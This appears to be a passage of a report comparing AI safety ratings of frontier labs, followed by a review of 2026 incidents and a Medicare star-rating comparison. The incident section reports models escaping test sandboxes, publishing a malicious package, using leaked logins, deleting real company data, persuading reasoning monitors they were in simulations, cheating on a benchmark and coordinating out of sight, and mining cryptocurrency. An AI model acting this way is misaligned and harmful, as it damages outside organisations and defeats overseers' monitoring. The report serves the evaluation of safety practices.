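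This makes Anthropic's fourth place more impressive, because it finished ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta without writing a report. The AI Safety Index does not allow a similar estimate, although the five companies that answered its survey took the top five places.

Taking part also teaches a company what the scorers want. In 2025 the researchers gave participants a sample answer for each indicator, and IBM followed the samples' format in nearly all its answers. But IBM also supplied real facts, including an estimate that its model had cost $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's research centre has partnerships with both IBM and Google. There is no sign of favouritism in Google's score of 41, and anyone can check IBM's score of 95 against its published report.

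### Meta and OpenAI fall from the top to the bottom

Six companies have appeared in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Meta and OpenAI were first and second of the six in 2023, and by 2025 they were sixth and fifth. The rank correlation between those two editions is −0.66, so the order came closer to reversing than to staying the same. (One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in this table fit the published average.)

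The new indicators can't explain all of this, because the order changed before the researchers introduced them. OpenAI's score rose by a point in 2024, but it fell from second to fourth because AI21 Labs and Anthropic overtook it by disclosing more. Meta fell one place that year and four more in 2025.

Meta's score fell in 2025 partly because the company published less. It had released a technical report for Llama 2 but released none for Llama 4. It stopped disclosing which kinds of behaviour it tries to prevent in its model, and it named the type of chip it had used for training but not how many. OpenAI also stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and it published much less about how it enforces its usage rules for o3 than it had for GPT-4.

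The median change in scores gives a rough way to separate the effect of the new indicators from that of a company's own conduct. For the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, it was a loss of 6 points. If the stricter indicators lowered every company's score by about that much, Meta lost another 23 points and OpenAI another 8 for reasons specific to each company. On this estimate, Meta's score fell mostly because of its own conduct, while OpenAI dropped in the ranking largely because other companies disclosed more.

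The indicators probably didn't affect every company equally. IBM gained 31 points in the same year. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in computing power may treat the details as a competitive secret. New indicators on the total cost of a model, or on the computing power used for experiments, could therefore have lowered Meta's and OpenAI's scores more than IBM's. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer, but nine are too few to rank six companies.

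Another edition with the 2025 indicators would show how much companies' scores change when the indicators stay the same. As of July 2026, the newest edition on the index's website was from December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the 2025 paper, not a new edition.

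## How far the raters agree

Four raters have scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and in their latest scores they agree on which company ranks higher in eight of the ten pairs. Both disputed pairs include Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of safety research but makes few firm promises.

These four raters are the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI, the team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch alone. UC Berkeley has also assessed four of the five companies.

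### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman lists actions that would reduce extreme risks from AI and uses public information to judge how far each company takes them. AI Lab Watch groups these actions into seven domains. The weights reflect how important each domain is for safety and how much the available evidence reveals about it. These are the scores as of July 13, 2025:

| Domain | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
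|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 27% | 44% | 32% | 29% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Safety research | 14% | 68% | 37% | 56% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 32% | 13% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
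| Weighted score | | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |

Scheming means a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. Scheming and security make up a third of the total weight, but no company scored above 8% in either, so they account for little of the difference between companies' scores. Each of the top three companies got about three quarters of its total score from testing and research.

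Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI depends on how much each category counts. OpenAI scored higher on testing, misuse and information sharing. It would overtake Google DeepMind if information sharing counted for about 23% of the total instead of 8%.

Stein-Perlman's site describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls" and says that its author endorses the words more than the numbers. When a reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) asked why the site displays so many scores, Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which is a fair question because the percentages measure distance from an ideal that one person defined.

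The scorecard has only one judge, so inter-rater agreement can't be calculated and no second scorer can catch mistakes. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated it on September 15, 2025, so it doesn't cover any models or policies from 2026.

### Berkeley's assessment

According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the April 2026 Berkeley assessment compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority risk-management practices for general-purpose AI. It found "varying levels of alignment" with these practices and called for better documentation and stronger controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release.

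eWeek gives no scores and doesn't say which company did best. The assessment therefore can't support or contradict anyone's ranking, although its criticisms resemble those of the other raters.

### Five companies in order

The table shows two editions of the AI Safety Index, because the choice of edition changes the results.

| Rating | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
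| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 | 14 |
| UC Berkeley, April 2026 | No score reported | No score reported | No score reported | No score reported | Not assessed |

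SaferAI's scores describe frameworks from 2025. The Future of Life Institute says that SaferAI has since updated its ratings, in July 2026.

For five companies, the formula for the rank correlation becomes ρ = 1 − Σd²/20. SaferAI and the Winter 2025 Index agree on first and second place, but they differ by one place for Google DeepMind, two for Meta and one for xAI. The squares add up to 6, so ρ is 0.70. The other pairs work the same way:

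| | SaferAI | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, Winter 2025 | 0.70 | | | |
| Index, Summer 2026 | 0.90 | 0.90 | | |
| AI Lab Watch | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Transparency index | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Correlations this high can occur by chance when raters rank only five companies. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.70 with any given order, so a rater who ranked the companies at random would reach 0.70 about 12% of the time. The chance is 7% for 0.80 and 4% for 0.90.

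The figures are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. SaferAI's top two companies are about one point apart, and Meta and Google DeepMind are even closer. Reversing the order of either pair, or both, would put SaferAI's correlation with the Winter 2025 Index between 0.60 and 0.90.

For the correlation between SaferAI's ratings and the Index's, 0.70 is a fairer estimate than 0.90. The 0.70 comes from the Index's Winter 2025 edition, which used evidence up to November 2025. Its reviewers assessed the same versions of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks as Stelling and colleagues did. The correlation rose to 0.90 in the next edition because Meta overtook xAI. The Index's Safety Frameworks domain accounts for at most a third of that shift between the two companies. Most of it came from things SaferAI doesn't assess, such as Meta's published test results and xAI's missing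 survey.

The correlations also depend on which companies are included. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba lowers the correlation between the transparency index and the Winter 2025 Index from 0.80 to 0.71. Adding Amazon lowers the transparency index's correlation with SaferAI from 0.70 to 0.54, because Amazon ranks third of six for transparency but fifth for its framework. The perfect correlation with AI Lab Watch falls to 0.83 when DeepSeek is included.

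The transparency index awards points for disclosing facts about training data and energy use, and doesn't try to measure safety. Yet its ranking matches SaferAI's as closely as AI Lab Watch's does. Correlations of this size are therefore weak evidence that the safety raters are measuring safety. The raters may partly be measuring how much each company publishes. Companies that publish more may also be safer, but the correlations don't show whether they are.

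### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%. AI Lab Watch had Meta far behind, at 5% and 21% in July 2025. (Stelling and colleagues quote 20% for Google DeepMind.)

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since they assess only frameworks. They credit Meta with more explicit risk modelling and more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework more often uses discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

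Google DeepMind made a similar point when SaferAI released its July 2025 scores. A spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, agreed that the company does some good safety research, but said it scored low because its policies contain few solid commitments.

The numbers mostly support this explanation. About 70% of the gap on AI Lab Watch comes from testing and safety research. SaferAI gives credit for promising to test models, but not for published results or research papers. The two raters are closer in the areas they both cover. SaferAI's security and safeguards dimension also puts Google DeepMind ahead, by 27% to 20%.

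Meta overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings after SaferAI narrowed its scope from everything a company had published to frameworks alone. TIME reports that Meta scored 14% in the first edition and that Google DeepMind scored higher than its July 2025 score of 20%, so Google DeepMind must have led by more than six points. After the change in scope, Meta led by two points. Part of the reversal came from Meta publishing its first framework in the meantime.

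Google DeepMind beats Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's domains, so different weights can't explain its lead there. SaferAI ranks Meta higher, but Google DeepMind would overtake it if security and safeguards made up about a third of the total instead of a quarter, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally.

Even the risk modelling that Stelling and colleagues emphasise gives Meta little net advantage over Google DeepMind. Meta gains almost three points of the total from it, but Google DeepMind makes up most of that difference by covering more of the known risks.

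### When other reviewers use SaferAI's criteria

If scope alone explained the raters' disagreement, reviewers who looked only at frameworks should rate Meta and Google DeepMind about equally, as SaferAI does. The AI Safety Index comes close to testing this, because its own reviewers score its Safety Frameworks domain using criteria taken from SaferAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
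|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Index reviewers, Summer 2025 | C | C | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Index reviewers, Winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| Index reviewers, Summer 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |

In Summer 2025 the reviewers' grades fell into the same two groups as SaferAI's scores, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the other three. But the grading material for that edition included percentages for each of SaferAI's criteria, probably SaferAI's own marks. For risk governance, the sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Anthropic at 48%, OpenAI at 38%, xAI at 23%, Google DeepMind at 16% and Meta at 15%. Seeing another rater's marks before grading is likely to influence reviewers.

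For Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) used a different layout, setting the frameworks beside the relevant parts of the European Code of Practice, apparently without the percentages. This time the reviewers disagreed with SaferAI about Google DeepMind. They gave it a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI and more than 0.6 grade points above Meta.

Scope alone can't easily explain this result, because both sets of judges were assessing frameworks. The weights of SaferAI's four dimensions can't explain it either. Google DeepMind doesn't beat Anthropic in any dimension and ties with it only in risk analysis, where Meta beats both, so no set of weights would put Google DeepMind level with the two leaders and leave Meta well behind. The reviewers must have judged at least some of the same material differently, or given individual criteria very different weights.

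One likely reason is that SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a threshold, while the Index's reviewers can also judge whether the threshold is any good. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive, but said its trigger for safeguards was too high and it was unclear who made the decisions.

Several other factors complicate this comparison. Google DeepMind had published a new version of its framework since the summer, and two reviewers had joined the panel. The company had also answered the institute's survey, which includes questions about safety practices and frameworks, while Meta hadn't. The reviewers therefore had some evidence about Google DeepMind that SaferAI didn't use. Reviewers who admire the company's research may also read its framework more generously. But the new version alone shouldn't have made so much difference, because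 SaferAI also assessed it and left the company's score at 20%.

By Summer 2026 the reviewers ranked the companies in almost the same order as SaferAI, with Google DeepMind only a third of a letter grade above Meta. For that edition SaferAI had also given the institute the evidence behind its own assessment. But several companies had changed their frameworks by then, so the closer match doesn't show that the two groups would now agree about the same documents.

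SaferAI therefore disagrees with AI Lab Watch mostly about scope, and with the Winter 2025 reviewers mostly about measurement. Stelling and colleagues say that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other". That is right about AI Lab Watch, but less convincing for the Winter 2025 reviewers, who used SaferAI's own criteria.

### Shared evidence

The Index uses material from, or closely connected to, each of the other three raters:

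| Source | Where the Index uses it |
|---|---|
| SaferAI's criteria and evidence | All four indicators in Safety Frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research | One of four indicators in Existential Safety |
| Benchmarks from the Stanford centre behind the transparency index | Two of nine indicators in Current Harms |

Raters borrow from each other in other cases too. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's own draft framework. Some institutions are also connected to more than one rating. Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at UC Berkeley, served on the Index's panel in Winter 2025, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, has served on every panel. eWeek attributes the April 2026 assessment to UC Berkeley but doesn't say which part of the university produced it.

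Using SaferAI's work makes the Index better informed, because SaferAI has read the frameworks more closely than a volunteer reviewer could in a few days. It also avoids duplicated effort. But readers who see the two agree about a framework may assume they reached that view separately, when SaferAI supplied much of the Index's evidence.

The direct borrowing has little effect on the overall ranking. If the Summer 2026 Index left out both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, the five companies would still finish in the same order.

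The raters' shared reliance on what companies publish probably matters more. If xAI tested its models thoroughly but published nothing about the tests, every rater would underrate the company. If a company described a safeguard that didn't work, several raters might give the company credit for it. In both cases, the raters' agreement would look like evidence that their ratings were accurate.

If four equally good raters make independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the typical error in half. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging cuts it by only 21%, and the four raters are about as informative as 1.6 independent ones. The 0.5 is an invented figure, and the true correlation is unknown.

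The raters may also share an outlook. Axios notes that the Index's panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI, and Stein-Perlman openly worries about an existential catastrophe. That could explain why they all grade the industry harshly, but it less easily explains why they agree on how the developers rank.

### What the raters agree on

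In the latest scores, all four raters put Anthropic first among the five companies, xAI last, and OpenAI ahead of Meta. They therefore agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs of companies. Four randomly shuffled lists would agree on only about one pair in eight, so this is far more agreement than chance would produce, though it is less impressive because the raters share evidence. If the Winter 2025 Index were used instead of the Summer 2026 one, the raters would also disagree on the order of Meta and xAI.

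Anthropic's first place is more secure with some raters than with others. Wan and colleagues found that on the transparency index, Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and matched all of its disclosures except a policy on deleting data and rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems. Almost any weights would therefore keep Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic also has a clear lead on the AI Safety Index, but the one-point gap in SaferAI's ratings is too small to separate the two companies.

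The raters' disagreement over OpenAI and Google DeepMind is more serious than their disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta. Only SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, and the gap is smaller than its likely scoring error. But SaferAI puts OpenAI 13 points above Google DeepMind, and the Index also rates OpenAI higher, while AI Lab Watch and the transparency index put Google DeepMind ahead. Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch comes mainly from research and planning, whereas SaferAI gives OpenAI credit for firmer and more complete commitments. Someone choosing between the two companies would first have to decide whether research and planning matter more than commitments.

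The safety raters also agree that the whole industry is poorly prepared for losing control of an AI system. No company has scored above a D+ for Existential Safety on the Index or above 8% for preventing scheming on AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues call safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and say that companies usually describe research directions instead of specific measures.

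The raters disagree much more about how far apart the companies are than about their order. Meta's score is about 67% of Anthropic's on the transparency index, 62% on SaferAI's rating and 50% on the Summer 2026 Index, but only 17% on AI Lab Watch. The rank correlations don't reflect these differences, because all four raters put Anthropic ahead of Meta.

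## Safety events of 2026 compared with the grades

Between July and September 2026, the four companies with the highest grades on the AI Safety Index all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. No model from the five lower-rated companies is publicly known to have done so. If grades were unrelated to break-ins, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. Better-rated companies have worse safety records on this simple count, probably because the leading companies have models capable of breaking into real systems, test them for this ability and examine the results.

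The table lists these and two other 2026 events alongside the July 2026 grades and the indicator closest to the weakness in each case. The Index used evidence available up to June 3.

| Event | Company and overall grade | Closest indicator | Public by June 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic, C+ | Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | No |
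| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers | OpenAI, C | Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | No |
| Gemini models entered three companies' systems | Google DeepMind, C | Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | No |
| The Muse Spark model entered another company's systems | Meta, D+ | Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | No |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, C | Dangerous Capability Evaluations | No |
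| Grok produced sexualised images of real people | xAI, F | Major Safety Incidents and Response | Yes |

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic has published the most detail. In September 2026 it described four incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden text. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

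The indicator on internal monitoring covers whether a company can detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when it uses its own models. It belongs to Existential Safety, where the reviewers had given Anthropic only a D+. But none of the six indicators in Risk Assessment covers whether a test environment is properly cut off from the internet. A company gets credit there for testing whether its models can hack, even if the test itself is unsafe.

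Reading Anthropic's documents more closely would not have revealed the problem, because Anthropic didn't know about it. The company writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In July it explained the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the target was real and found that the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. A reviewer grading Anthropic in August would have relied on an honest but mistaken account.

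Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the PyPI incident because the monitor accepted Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of the Index's reviewers had already called this kind of monitoring untrustworthy in July. The incident supports the low Existential Safety grades given to the whole industry, but it doesn't show that the companies are ranked correctly.

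The Google and Meta incidents were very similar. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models got into three companies' servers in May during a test by the security firm Irregular. Meta blamed its own incident on a misconfiguration by the same firm, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold). Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher than Meta on the Index, but nothing in these two incidents suggests a difference of that size.

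The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Irregular was also involved in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The four companies' cases are therefore not independent, and they partly reflect one contractor's mistakes. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas at Anthropic and Meta the connection was open by accident. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a benchmark and had helped each other through an internal message board without the company's knowledge.

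### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers' estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. xAI first blamed its users. On January 15 it announced technical measures to stop such edits on X, but investigators found that the separate Grok app could still make the images.

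This is the closest thing to a test of whether the Index can predict harm, because the Winter 2025 edition had come out the month before. That edition gave xAI an F for Current Harms, which was a warning, but xAI's overall D ranked it fourth of eight companies. Someone who read only the overall ranking would have thought xAI safer than half the companies rated.

One correct warning is weak evidence that the grades are reliable. The F may have had little to do with images, since the domain's benchmarks mostly test text. The most relevant indicator, which covers major incidents, was not added until the next edition, and it records harm only after journalists or researchers have found it.

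### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope it had permission to work in and at reporting back to users what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

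The decision can count in OpenAI's favour. The company ran the tests, had a standard and gave up a launch a day before its annual developer conference, which fits its first place in Risk Assessment. But OpenAI had also trained a model more deceptive than its predecessor, in the same summer that two of its models escaped containment. A company with no standard would have released the model without announcing a problem.

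A rater would need to know how often other companies' models fail similar tests, and what those companies do next, to interpret the event. That information is rarely public. OpenAI confirmed its decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

OpenAI had also changed its procedures since the Index's June cut-off. The Index criticised the company for finishing outside tests of a model only after staff were using it widely. For GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. If the company applies that evaluation consistently, its July grade understates this part of its safety work.

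### Why a count of incidents cannot settle validity

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four things:

Disclosed incidents = test runs × chance of an incident per run × share noticed × share disclosed

Only the second factor is good evidence of how safely a model behaves. The other three are probably higher at the leading companies. Greater capability can also raise the second, because a weak model can't break into a well-defended system even if it tries.

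Anthropic's figures show how much the number of incidents depends on the number of runs. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A hypothetical company with the same rate but only 5,000 runs would have an 81% chance of having no incidents. This calculation is rough because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise.

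Companies also have to look for incidents. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed an incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Mistral could not scan transcripts from customers who run its models on their own computers. It told Axios that businesses decide for themselves how to deploy its models, so Mistral may never hear about an incident.

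Lower-rated companies have had incidents too. During training, an Alibaba agent opened a hidden connection to an outside address and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity before the research team noticed, and the company described the episode in a research paper. Google, by contrast, kept its May incidents quiet for months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). A count of public incidents made in August would have missed them, making Google's record look better than it was.

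A single outside tester can remove some of these differences. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Claude Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence against Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because differences in what the companies disclose can't explain the gap between their counts. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the Mythos 5 case as one incident with a series of unauthorised actions, so most of the total may come from very few runs.

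Models from the same company can also behave very differently, but Anthropic has one grade for all of its models. When Anthropic recreated one of its misconfigured exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Even a complete list of incidents would not settle how to weigh them. OpenAI banned a user's account eight months before that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and its staff had reportedly recommended telling the police. News reports have linked Claude to the targeting of an Iranian school in an American strike that killed more than 100 people, but Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied any involvement. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the worse record depends largely on how much blame for these deaths one assigns to each developer.

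Nine companies are also too few for a convincing statistical test. The rank correlation between grades and safety records would have to reach about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

There is hardly any track record for catastrophes, the main concern of most safety frameworks. If something has not happened in n independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n. Nine companies operating for three years without a catastrophe would provide 27 company-years, which would rule out only annual risks above about 11%. Even a company with an appallingly high annual risk of 5% has an 86% chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe, and its record would then look the same as that of a company a hundred times safer.

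### Pause commitments that companies rewrote

Ratings based on promises can be tested more directly by checking whether the promises last until the company might have to keep them. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has stated that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). One of the Index's reviewers said that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

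Anthropic and OpenAI now both endorse the option of a pause, but their conditions would require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ends.

SaferAI takes the text of a framework at face value, so its grade can go out of date when the company rewrites the policy. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all issued newer documents than those SaferAI scored in 2025. The Index's grades can go out of date just as quickly. The Index gave OpenAI a C+ for a framework dated April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI overhauled its controls and described the original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety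 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The C+ does not cover the new controls, which might deserve a higher or lower grade.

Raters could reduce this problem by listing the policy version beside each grade and suspending the grade when a company changes the relevant passage. California requires developers to justify material changes within 30 days, which would help raters notice them.

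A company may also do more than its weakened promise requires. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September OpenAI said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. Both pauses were partial, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to join. A rating of its written commitments would reflect the 2025 loophole but not the pauses.

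### What assessors with inside access can see

After its incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gets at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period, and conversations with employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Unlike the Index's reviewers, an investigator with this access can check whether an explanation fits the transcripts, or whether a monitor that a company describes would have caught a known failure.

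In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring after a review with access inside the company.

Anthropic chose its investigator and agreed the terms of access, and a company that dislikes scrutiny can decline to invite anyone. The Index's reviewers also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. An inside investigation covers one company's systems and produces no score to compare with a rival's. It provides much better evidence than a public rating about whether a particular safeguard works, but it can't support a ranking until the other companies admit assessors on similar terms.

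### Proposals for graded audits

Graded audits would make inside assessments easier to compare. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how thorough the audit was, so a company could be audited at a high level and still get poor results, and a buyer or regulator would need both the level and the findings.

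Legislation has so far dealt mainly with who audits and when. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires independent audits. The Index's panel welcomed the requirement but warned that it will matter only if officials enforce it rigorously. California's system of accredited auditors remains voluntary for developers. OpenAI has backed the bill behind it, Senate Bill 813, along with Assembly Bill 1405, which deals with standards for AI auditors.

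Grades would be comparable only if auditors applied the same tests to every company and published at least a summary of the results. Common standards for auditors would not be enough on their own, because auditors could still check only whether each company follows its own framework, which would favour companies that promise little.

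## Ratings that already carry money: Medicare stars and sustainability scores

The US government will pay health insurers at least $13.4 billion extra in 2026 because of their star ratings, according to KFF's *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion* (2026). These insurers run Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, which covers older and disabled Americans. Fund managers use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to choose investments, and some banks use them to set interest rates. Both systems are much larger than AI safety ratings, and researchers and courts have had years to find their faults.

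### From 43 measures to one star rating

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, rates insurers' contracts, each of which can include several plans. According to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026), a contract can be rated on up to 43 measures, covering areas such as cancer screening, flu vaccination, customer service and members' opinions of their plan.

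For each measure, CMS sets thresholds called cut points, which turn a contract's result into a whole number of stars from one to five. If the cut point for four stars is 80%, an insurer that screens 79.9% of eligible members gets three stars, and one that screens 80% gets four. CMS then takes a weighted average of the stars, adds a reward for consistently high performance, and rounds the result to the nearest half star.

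CMS also groups the measures into domains, but only for display. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, domain ratings don't count toward the overall rating, so a measure's weight doesn't depend on how many others share its domain, unlike in the AI Safety Index. The regulations also require statistical tests for measures based on patient surveys. Whether a contract gets five stars on one of these measures depends partly on how reliable its score is and whether the score is significantly above the national average. None of the AI ratings has a comparable test.

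In the 2027 ratings, 188 of 508 contracts got at least four stars. They cover about 71% of members.

### What half a star is worth

Insurers need at least four stars to earn a bonus. Medicare sets the most it will pay per member in each county, called the benchmark, and each insurer bids what it expects basic coverage to cost. If the bid is below the benchmark, the insurer receives its bid plus part of the difference, called a rebate. At four stars or more, the benchmark usually rises by five percentage points of local Medicare spending, or ten in some urban counties. The insurer's share of the difference also depends on its rating.

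An invented example shows how uneven the steps are. Local spending is $1,000 a month per person, the ordinary benchmark is also $1,000, and the insurer bids $900:

| Rating | Benchmark | Insurer's share of the difference | Monthly rebate per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars | $1,000 | 50% | $50.00 |
| 3.5 stars | $1,000 | 65% | $65.00 |
| 4 stars | $1,050 | 65% | $97.50 |
| 4.5 stars | $1,050 | 70% | $105.00 |
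| 5 stars | $1,050 | 70% | $105.00 |

In the example, going from 3.5 to 4 stars is worth $32.50 a month per member, more than four times as much as going from 4 to 4.5. For a contract with 100,000 members, that comes to $39 million a year, or $390 per member. KFF puts the average gain from the bonus close to that, at $381 a year per member in plans that individuals buy.

Because CMS rounds to the nearest half star, an insurer needs an average of 3.75 to reach four stars. One Elevance contract scored 3.749565, about 0.0004 points short, and CMS gave it 3.5 stars. Elevance sued, arguing that CMS had broken its own rules by rounding down. According to the journalist Novak Jones, the government replied that a win for Elevance would invite yearly challenges from every insurer that narrowly missed a cutoff. OpenAI also narrowly missed a cutoff, falling 0.02 points short of a C+ on the latest AI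 Safety Index, but this affected only its publicity.

### Cut points that move every year

CMS recalculates the cut points each year from insurers' results, so a contract can do as well as the year before and still lose a star because other insurers improved.

Oliver Wyman's *Bar Keeps Rising For Medicare Advantage Star Ratings* reports that the share of members in contracts that earned a bonus fell from 89% under the 2022 ratings to 63% under the 2025 ratings. Lagasse's *Insurers will make $11.8 billion in Medicare Advantage quality bonus payments* reports that policies adopted during the pandemic had temporarily raised some ratings, so the 2022 figure was partly inflated.

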